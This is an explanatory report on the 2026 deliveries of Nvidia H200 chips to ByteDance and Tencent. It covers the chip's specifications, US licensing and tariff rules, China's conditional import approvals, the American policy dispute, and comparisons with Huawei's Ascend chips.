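# ByteDance, Tencent and the First 10,000-Chip Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 to China in 2026

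## The H200 chip and the two governments that control its sale

The H200 is a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia designs for building and running AI models. On 18 August, the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China in the summer of 2026. A few other Chinese companies could soon get shipments of similar size. Reuters, in a story Deccan Chronicle published as *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), said it could not immediately verify the report, though a senior US official had told Congress in July that a small number of H200s had gone to China.

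ByteDance is the company behind the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok, and Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. Moon (2026) notes in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* that both companies develop and train their own AI models and agents. ByteDance's models are called Seed and Doubao, and Tencent has released models under the name Hunyuan since 2023. Both companies also rent computing power abroad, which gives them access to Nvidia hardware beyond the 10,000 chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which relays another Financial Times report, Tencent is to use 6,000 newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia through the British firm Nscale.

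### Training, inference and memory

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce text, a chip combines these numbers with the input through multiplication and addition to calculate which token (a piece of text, roughly a short word) should come next. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. An AI chip performs hundreds of trillions of these per second by doing thousands at once. How much of that speed a developer can use depends on the chip's memory. Memory size limits how many parameters the chip can hold, and memory bandwidth limits how fast they reach the arithmetic units.

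Training is the computation that builds the model. The chips predict each next token in a batch of text. Software then measures the errors, works out how much each parameter contributed to them, and adjusts every parameter slightly. A large run repeats this for weeks over trillions of tokens, using thousands of chips at once.

Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it has two phases. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that a chip first processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together. This phase resembles training, and arithmetic speed often limits it. The chip then generates the answer one token at a time. It must read the weights from memory again for every new token, so memory bandwidth limits this phase and much of the arithmetic capacity sits idle.

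A standard formula puts a number on this. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use it throughout their survey:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the task performs for each byte it reads. For an H200 working with 16-bit numbers, P is 989 trillion operations per second and B is 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so a task must perform about 206 operations per byte to keep the chip fully busy. Training can easily exceed that, because the chip uses each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. Generating an answer for a single user takes only about one operation per byte, because each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. At that ratio, the H200 would reach about half a percent of its peak speed. Operators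 raise the ratio by serving many users in one batch, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them, but it still has to read each user's stored context separately.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up 140 GB in 16-bit form, by Patel and Singh's figures, so it only just fits in the memory of one H200. A conversation of 128,000 tokens would need another 42.9 GB to store intermediate results for reuse. Even without those results, the H200 takes about 29 milliseconds to read 140 GB once, which limits a single user's answer to around 34 tokens per second.

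Training the same model takes far more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps error signals and running averages alongside the weights. That adds up to 1.1 terabytes, nearly all the memory of eight H200s, before counting intermediate results. On chips with less memory, developers have to split the model into more parts, and the chips spend more time exchanging data.

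### The H200 beside Nvidia's other chips

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and went on sale in 2024. According to Nvidia, it has 141 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) and a maximum power draw of 700 watts. Nvidia's data sheet also lists 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) in 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 in 8-bit, but both figures assume "sparsity", meaning that two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training runs do not use sparsity, so the usable peaks are half as high, at 989 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 in 8-bit. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists these lower values. The two sets of figures are easy to confuse because 1,979 appears in both. Using fewer bits per number makes the arithmetic faster but the rounding errors larger.

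The H20 is a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to meet earlier US limits on exports to China. The table compares its specifications, from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, with those of the H200. All speeds are without sparsity.

| | H20 | H200 | H200 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 1.2 times |
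| Peak speed, 16-bit | 148 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 6.7 times |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 296 TFLOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS | 6.7 times |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1.75 times |

News reports usually call the H200 "almost six times as powerful" as the H20, the wording used in Reuters' *Alibaba, ByteDance Eager for H200 Chips* (2025). The figure refers to arithmetic speed and comes from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The chips' specifications give a ratio of 6.7, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) gives "over six times". Perhaps the lower figure mistakes the increase (5.7 times more) for the ratio.

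The H200 has only a fifth more bandwidth than the H20, so a company that wants chips mainly for generating answers gains much less from the switch than one that wants to train models. The Council on Foreign Relations says training needs both fast arithmetic and high bandwidth, while the Institute for Progress considers arithmetic the usual bottleneck. On either view, the H200 was a much larger concession to Chinese developers than the H20 had been.

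The H200 is slower than chips from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. According to the Institute for Progress, a server with eight B300s, the top Blackwell model in late 2025, delivers 36,000 TFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and 64 TB/s of bandwidth, while a server with eight H200s delivers 16,000 TFLOPS and 38.4 TB/s. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot, but the institute knew of no frontier developer using this to speed up training. Each H200 costs less than a Blackwell chip, and buyers can make up for its lower speed by using more of them. The institute estimated that an H200 cluster with the same training power as a Blackwell cluster would cost about 50% more.

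In *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, Mo, Pan and Goh reported the Institute for Progress's performance-per-dollar figures as speed, describing Blackwell as 1.5 times faster for training and five times faster for inference. The inference figure is also the top of a range that begins near parity. Nvidia advertises a much larger lead, of up to 30 times the inference performance, on a workload that suits Blackwell especially well. The institute was critical of the exports, and a small Blackwell lead helps its case, but it lists each adjustment it made to Nvidia's figure.

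Rubin follows Blackwell, and *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026) puts the H200 at least two generations behind Nvidia's most powerful chips. The H200 was still useful for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters used mainly Hopper chips, the H200's generation, and that earlier generations had stayed in use for frontier training for about four years. The cluster count was eight months old when the Financial Times published its report, and Nvidia had been putting most of its production into newer chips.

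### US controls from October 2022 to December 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, first restricted exports of Nvidia's leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with a slower link between chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600), and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A year later BIS restricted those versions too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the new rules considered "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, and how densely a chip packs that performance. The H200's total is 15,832 (1,979 times 8), according to Bernstein Research figures cited by the South China Morning Post. The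 2023 rules also required licences worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much slower arithmetic but fast memory. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory itself.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, which the Trump administration later rescinded. In the spring the new administration required a licence for the H20. It agreed to grant one in July, and in August it approved sales on the condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. By then China's internet regulator had raised security concerns about the H20, and in September it effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. On 8 December the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, though Blackwell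 chips remained off limits. By then, Reuters had reported, Beijing had barred Chinese technology companies and government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

### Export licence and import approval

A legal delivery of H200s to mainland China therefore needs two permissions. The first is a US export licence, which BIS grants for a named buyer and a maximum number of chips. The Financial Times put that maximum at 100,000 per company, while Goel, drawing on Reuters, gave 75,000. A US rule of January 2026 also requires, among other conditions, that the buyer show adequate security procedures and keep the chips out of military use. The second permission is import approval from the Chinese government. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, decides on purchases, and James (2026) described the process as case by case in *H200 AI GPUs finally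 reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

A sale needs approval from both governments, so a licence for 100,000 chips is a poor guide to how many will arrive. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the main barrier to shipments was Beijing's hesitation, not American licensing. The uncertainty remained in August, when Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, told customers that they could again order products containing the H200, but each purchase still needed the NDRC's consent.

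The two governments also draw the border in different places. Hong Kong is part of China, but the Basic Law, the territory's constitutional document, makes it a free port and a separate customs territory (Hong Kong Economic and Trade Office, 2018), so a chip that lands there has not entered the mainland. US export law also treated Hong Kong separately until December 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) ended the distinction. Since then, the rules have treated Hong Kong like the rest of China except in a small number of cases, as the lawyers McAllister and Jin (2020) explained in *BIS Amended the EAR to Treat Hong Kong the Same as China*.

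An H200 bound for Hong Kong needs the same kind of American licence as one bound for Shenzhen, but it does not cross the mainland's customs border. Chinese regulators used this difference, telling companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong and run them there. This would give the companies more computing power while protecting the mainland market for Chinese chipmakers. However, Hong Kong has little spare data-centre space or electricity, and Goel noted that companies could struggle to use large numbers of the chips there.

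## December 2025 to June 2026: Washington licenses the sales and Beijing blocks them

President Donald Trump announced on Truth Social on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries, and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", according to the German broadcaster DW. Trump had informed China's president, Xi Jinping, who "responded positively". The decision did not cover the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips (Fortune, 2025). It was not yet clear who would approve the customers or how the government would collect its 25%.

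By the end of December, Chinese companies had still ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), a Reuters story based on five unnamed sources. About 100,000 of the units in stock were GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with an Nvidia processor. One source said Nvidia had asked TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, to make more, and that work was expected to start in the second quarter of 2026.

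Nvidia planned to charge around $27,000 per chip, depending on the size of the order. A module of eight would cost about 1.5 million yuan, compared with 1.2 million for eight of the much slower H20s and over 1.75 million for eight H200s on the grey market. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia's chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed H200 sales, according to BNN Bloomberg, citing the South China Morning Post. That would buy roughly 530,000 H200s at the module price. But Beijing had not approved any shipments and Washington had not published its conditions, so the orders for two million chips showed what Chinese companies hoped to buy but gave little indication of what Nvidia could deliver.

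### The January rule, condition by condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posted its terms on 13 January 2026, and they took effect two days later when the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the "presumption of denial" for the H200 and similar chips going to China, under which BIS refused a license unless the applicant could overcome that presumption. BIS now decides case by case if the exporter certifies that a list of conditions is met. Without those certifications the presumption of denial still applies, and BIS can still refuse an exporter that supplies them all.

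To qualify, a chip needs a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is under both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s. The rule also lists AMD's MI325X as a chip that qualifies. A Blackwell B300 exceeds both limits, since the Institute for Progress's server figures imply at least 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s per chip. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't get a new model approved by designing it to fall just under the limits, as it did after the rules of 2022 and 2023.

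Under the supply condition, exports to China may not delay any US customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, so a shortage of Blackwells could in principle hold up a shipment of H200s. Production for China also may not take factory capacity that would otherwise make equally advanced or better chips for US users. Nvidia could probably meet both requirements with chips it already had in stock. A new production run would be harder to justify, because it would use TSMC's 4-nanometre process when supplies elsewhere were tight. Nvidia told Reuters that licensed sales would have "no impact" on its ability to supply American customers.

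The rule caps each model's total exports to China and Macau at half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States between the model's launch and the date of the application. The rule's introduction states the cap in shipments and its binding text states it in processing performance, but the two are equivalent for a single model. Nvidia would have needed to ship four million H200s to US customers to fill all two million Chinese orders. The allowance stops growing once American customers move to newer chips.

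An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory can have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It checks that processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips do not exceed the figures in the application. It can test a representative sample instead of every chip. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for its clients until they find another.

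The exporter also confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that no party on the relevant US restricted lists takes part in the transaction. It must describe the physical security at the site where the chips will run.

The largest part of the list covers remote access, since a company can use a chip over the internet without possessing it. The buyer must have "Know Your Customer" procedures, which check who its clients are, to keep military and other barred users off the chips. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud users that are located or have a parent company in any of eight countries, including China. A Chinese cloud company would therefore have to disclose its intended Chinese clients for these chips to the US government.

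Cloud providers must also promise not to share the weights of models trained on the chips with any user not listed on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop them from publishing such weights, as Chinese developers often do. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of the certificates, but does not say how it would find out what happens inside a data centre in mainland China.

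The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Nvidia sent an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen, the presumption of denial would still apply.

### How the 25% payment works

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so without this restriction they would have no reason to pass through the United States on the way to China. The administration needed them to, because US law does not permit a direct fee on exports, as Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), another Reuters story, explained. It therefore taxes the chips as imports when they arrive for testing. The steps are:

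1. Nvidia brings the finished chips from Taiwan into the United States.
2. The importer pays a tariff of 25% of their value.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample.
4. Nvidia exports the chips to the licensed buyer and gets no refund of the tariff.

Trump imposed the tariff through a proclamation he signed on 14 January, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It applies to chips in two narrow bands. The first, which includes the H200, covers a processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. The second, which includes AMD's MI325X, covers a processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. The tariff would not apply to the H20, which has a processing performance of about 2,400.

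The proclamation exempts chips for use in American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector, so the tariff applies mainly to chips that will be re-exported. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the measure as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules that out. The BIS rule also requires the testing to take place in the "customs territory" of the United States. Goods in a foreign-trade zone, a kind of duty-free area, count as outside that territory, so Nvidia cannot avoid the tariff by having its chips tested there. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that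 chips arriving for testing would presumably owe the tariff first. Nvidia expected every H200 it shipped under licence to be taxed.

The tariff's official purpose is to protect national security by encouraging companies to make chips in the United States, which fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. This is a weak explanation for taxing chips that enter the country only to be tested before export.

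For 10,000 chips at the reported price, the payment would be:

10,000 × $27,000 = $270 million

25% × $270 million = $67.5 million

This assumes that the tariff applies to the full price. The customs value could be lower, for example if a distributor resells the chips at a markup. The $27,000 might also already include the tariff, since the price emerged three weeks after Trump announced the 25% rate. The value before tax would then be $21,600 per chip, and the government would collect $54 million on 10,000 chips. A tariff on the full $27,000 would have brought in $13.5 billion from the two million chips ordered.

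### Beijing's block and its conditional clearance

On the day BIS posted its rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. Customs authorities also told agents that week that the chips could not enter the country, according to *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*, a Reuters story in The Standard. One unnamed source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was permanent. They were discussing exemptions for research and universities.

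The White House already had a hint of this reaction. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported the BIS rule along with a remark by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200.

Two weeks later Beijing partly changed course. Four people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and that other companies were queuing for later approvals. But officials had not yet settled the conditions. A fifth person said the terms were too restrictive and that the companies were not turning their approvals into orders, as The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* reported on 28 January. Officials had earlier discussed requiring buyers to take a set proportion of Chinese chips with each H200 purchase.

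DeepSeek received a similar conditional approval, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. The industry and commerce ministries had granted the approvals, but the NDRC would decide the conditions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei on 29 January that the company had not heard of the first three approvals and that China still seemed to be finalising the licence. Nvidia would normally know if its orders had been approved, so the January clearance was probably closer to a decision in principle than to an import permit.

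### Why nothing had shipped by May

The American terms also caused delays. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Washington had been willing since about 21 January to license a sale to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the proposed Know Your Customer requirement, among other conditions. In The Standard's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, Nvidia replied that it was an intermediary and could not accept or reject terms on its own. It denied that customer checks were the problem and said the conditions had to be "commercially practical" or the market would move to foreign suppliers.

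Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing on 10 February that Nvidia "must live with" the terms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). Asked whether the Chinese could be trusted to respect limits on their use of the chips, he deferred to Trump. That month the US government granted Nvidia a licence to sell small numbers of H200s to specific Chinese customers.

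In March, US officials were considering a further limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, and AMD's MI325 chips would count towards it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). In January, Beijing had cleared the first three companies to buy an average of more than 133,000 chips each. The American cap would limit the three to 225,000 in total.

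On 17 March Huang told reporters that Nvidia had the necessary approvals from both governments and was restarting production for China. On 22 April Lutnick told a Senate hearing that no H200s had been sold. He said the Chinese government had "not let them, as of yet, buy the chips" because it wanted to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, pointed out the conflict in a letter of 5 May, which his office published as *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026). Coons asked how many chips the Commerce Department had licensed and how many had reached China.

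Nvidia's later statements support Lutnick on the main point. In May its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had not yet earned any revenue from the licences and was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country", as quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre computing out of its sales forecast for the next quarter. Huang may have meant approvals in principle, which both governments had given to some buyers.

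Lutnick's explanation leaves out the American side. The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*, the Reuters report on the April hearing, attributed the delay to disagreements over the terms in both countries. In May one source told Reuters that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and that a change on the US side had partly triggered this, though the source could not say what had changed. The tariff route had also worried officials in Beijing, who feared that someone could tamper with the chips during their stop in the United States.

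The full extent of the American approvals became public on 14 May, when Huang was in Beijing with Trump for a summit with Xi. Aaj TV carried the Reuters report that the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among them, as was the online retailer JD.com, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Buyers could order from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, but none of the chips had arrived. Three unnamed people supplied most of these details, though Lenovo confirmed on the record that it could sell H200s in China under Nvidia's export licence.

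| | Number of chips | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026, as of December 2025 | over 2,000,000 | BNN Bloomberg |
| Nvidia's stock, as of December 2025 | 700,000 | BNN Bloomberg |
| Beijing's conditional clearance for three companies, January 2026 | over 400,000 | The Standard |
| US approvals for about ten buyers at 75,000 each, May 2026 | about 750,000 | Aaj TV |
| Deliveries by 14 May 2026 | 0 | Aaj TV |

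The American approvals covered slightly more chips than Nvidia had in stock in December. If the Chinese government had allowed the imports that week, Nvidia could have filled most of the approved orders without making more chips, assuming it had not sold its stock elsewhere in the meantime.

### Chinese companies outside China

On 31 May BIS turned to another way Chinese companies could obtain chips, through their foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was located. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new scheme, exporters had reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

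It had not, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A bureau spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified rules in place since 2023. Reuters, in NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), called the guidance a move to close a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier. Companies may have used the loophole to send Blackwell and Rubin chips, which cannot be sold to mainland China, to Chinese firms' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Neither account gives the number of chips sent this way. Data-centre operators acting in good faith could keep using their existing hardware until further notice.

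Under the guidance, BIS would consider an H200 sale to ByteDance in Beijing case by case, but would apply a presumption of denial to the same sale to a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia. The guidance covered chip exports, but not computing power that Chinese companies rented from foreign owners of data centres.

### The American dispute over the sales

Huang based his case for selling on Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market. Nvidia once held about 95% of that market for advanced AI chips, and China supplied 13% of its revenue. By May 2026 Huang put the company's share at effectively zero, in a market he had valued at $50 billion for the year. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers increasingly advertised their use of domestic chips, including Huawei's. Nvidia argued that blocking all US exports had "only benefited foreign competition".

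The administration also made a strategic argument for the sales. Developers tune their software to a particular maker's chips, so a company that keeps buying from Nvidia has less reason to switch to Huawei, and Huawei has fewer customers to pay for its next generation of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its announcement of the January rule that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump had promised that the sales would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

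The market-share figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang said the share had shrunk to zero after Beijing effectively blocked the H20 from around August 2025. At least part of the loss therefore resulted from a Chinese decision that no American licence could reverse. Even with no H200 sales in China, Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was $81.6 billion, up 85% on a year earlier. American industry did not need the Chinese market to fund its research, although $50 billion a year would be a large addition even for Nvidia.

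Opponents in both parties thought the sales gave up too much. In a letter of 12 January, published by Representative Amo's office (2026), House members argued that years of export controls had worked, because China could not make the advanced chips its AI industry needed. Reuters' reporting on the orders supports them on this point. Chinese companies ordered two million H200s, which they would probably not have ordered if they had good domestic alternatives. Chinese chips had caught up with the H20 by the end of 2025, but none matched the H200, which specialists considered far more efficient than Huawei's Ascend 910C for training large models.

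According to the Institute for Progress, a B300 is 2.25 times as fast as an H200 in 8-bit arithmetic. At that ratio, the 750,000 chips that Washington had approved by May would have given Chinese companies the arithmetic speed of about 330,000 top Blackwell chips, even though Blackwell itself remained off limits. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* reported that Lutnick told senators in April that China was not getting the best American chips. This is true of each chip, but it does not account for how many chips China could buy.

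Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that every sale to China meant fewer Nvidia chips for American companies. The BIS rule forbids sales that have this effect, so his objection depends on how well the rule's supply condition works. In a letter to Lutnick on 14 January, the House Select Committee on China (2026) pointed out that the H200 needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers could not produce fast enough, and said it expected the shortage to last through 2026. The rule protects factory capacity for processors but does not mention capacity for memory, although its ban on delaying American orders might also cover delays caused by a memory shortage. The objection has little force for chips in Nvidia's stock, which already contain their memory, but much more for the roughly 1.3 million that Nvidia would have had to build to fill the rest of the orders.

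John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, offered evidence for the military objection. He wrote to Lutnick in January that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used, and he cited documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Coons argued more generally that the Communist Party and the army have so much control over private companies that a sale to any of them is a risk.

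The administration answered with the list of conditions, including a ban on military users and checks on remote access. These might stop the army from using the chips, but they offer less protection against it using a finished model, which it can copy without access to the data centre where a company trained it. The ban on passing on weights addresses this only if the Chinese developer complies and BIS can find out when it does not.

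Beijing's refusal to let the chips in complicated the arguments for and against the sales. If Chinese officials blocked the H200 to protect companies like Huawei, they evidently agreed with the Trump administration that American sales would slow those companies down. But Beijing could also admit enough H200s for the training work that Chinese chips do badly and reserve the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. The United States would then be selling China the computing power it most lacked without creating much of the dependence on American chips that was supposed to justify the sales.

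## July 2026: Beijing decides to admit a limited number for training

On 8 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s. Two people with direct knowledge of the matter told the site that the purchases would offset a shortage of AI chips caused by soaring demand. Until then Beijing had blocked the imports to protect Chinese chipmakers.

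Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in the weeks before the report that they might soon get permission, according to *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*, Sophia's Reuters summary of the report. Bloomberg's summary, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), in The Straits Times, said that officials had told the companies they would get permission. Neither summary names Tencent, one of the first two companies to receive chips that summer, so the list of three was probably incomplete.

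### The terms

Officials had not settled the total, but it could be fewer than 200,000 chips across all the companies, less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year. At Nvidia's reported price of about $27,000 each, 200,000 chips would cost about $5.4 billion. They would match about 89,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips in 8-bit arithmetic, based on the Institute for Progress's ratio of 2.25 H200s to one Blackwell. A single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwells, according to The Straits Times.

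Companies had to state in their applications how many chips they needed and why, and explain why they could not use a Chinese chip instead, according to Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*, published in the South China Morning Post. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) gives the fullest account of the other conditions. Companies could use the H200s only for training and had to run inference on Chinese processors. The H200s could process public data but not sensitive data, such as information about Chinese customers.

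*中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026), a South Korean news report, describes the same division between training and inference. Like Trivium China, it draws on The Information, so the two do not confirm each other. A separate source told Feng that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers. That supports the plan, but the 200,000 figure and the training rule still depend on The Information's two sources. The companies and the Chinese commerce ministry gave Reuters no immediate comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson told Bloomberg only that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent.

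Officials had discussed research exemptions and a required ratio of Chinese chips in January. They had also planned to bar the H200 from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026). It is unclear whether the July terms include that ban. A ratio would have made companies buy Chinese chips even if they had no use for them, whereas dividing the work by task gives Chinese chipmakers customers for the work their chips do best.

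### What is known about the approval procedure

The July accounts refer only to "officials" and "authorities", but the NDRC probably made the decisions, since it was responsible for the conditions in January and for approving each purchase in August. Together, the accounts suggest that a company files a request with a quantity, a purpose and a reason for not buying Chinese chips, and that the NDRC decides on that request alone. If so, an approval would give the company no claim to a second batch.

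Anonymous sources described the Chinese terms to reporters, whereas the American rule is a public document that lists every certificate an exporter must supply. Most other details of the Chinese terms are unknown, including how long a decision takes, whether each company has its own ceiling, and whether officials can withdraw an approval after delivery.

It is also unclear how Beijing would enforce the training rule. The same H200 can train models and answer users' requests, and a company short of chips has good reason to use it for both. The two tasks also overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers to a problem and the software adjusts its parameters to favour the good ones. Generating those answers is technically inference, but it happens during training. A strict ban on inference would rule out this standard training method, so officials presumably meant to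 keep the H200s from running services for the public.

### Huawei's Ascend chips compared with the H200

Whether a Chinese chip could replace the H200 depended mainly on Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to make three models in 2026: the Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025; the Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production in early 2026; and the Ascend 950DT, which has the same processor as the 950PR but faster memory and was due in the fourth quarter. The table compares them with the H200. The figures for the 950 models and for production come from Epoch AI, and those for the 910C's speed and memory come from Tom's Hardware.

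| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available from | 2025 | early 2026 | late 2026 | 2024 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 96 or 144 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 800 TFLOPS | about 500 TFLOPS | about 500 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | not supported | about 1,000 TFLOPS | about 1,000 TFLOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS |
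| Estimated production in 2026 | 430,000 | 750,000 | 320,000 | |

In 8-bit arithmetic the Ascend 950 is half as fast as the H200, so a developer would need about 2,000 of them to match 1,000 H200s, before any losses from software or extra traffic between chips. The 910C has 81% of the H200's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but it lacks an 8-bit format for fractional numbers, which the H200 uses to double its speed.

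Although the Ascend 950 replaces the 910C, it is slower in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI attributes this to where the chips are made. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC's process is less mature, and larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain defects, so Huawei probably shrank the design to get more working chips from each wafer.

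China could make very little high-bandwidth memory at the start of 2026, so Huawei seems to have given the 950PR a slower, more plentiful type, which leaves it with a third of the H200's bandwidth. The 950DT has 83% of the H200's bandwidth but was not yet on sale in July. The best domestic training chip that Chinese companies could buy that month was the 910C, the only Ascend available with high-bandwidth memory. A teardown of the 910C found memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies had stockpiled foreign memory before the American controls of December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026, which would leave Huawei unable to make the 910C in quantity.

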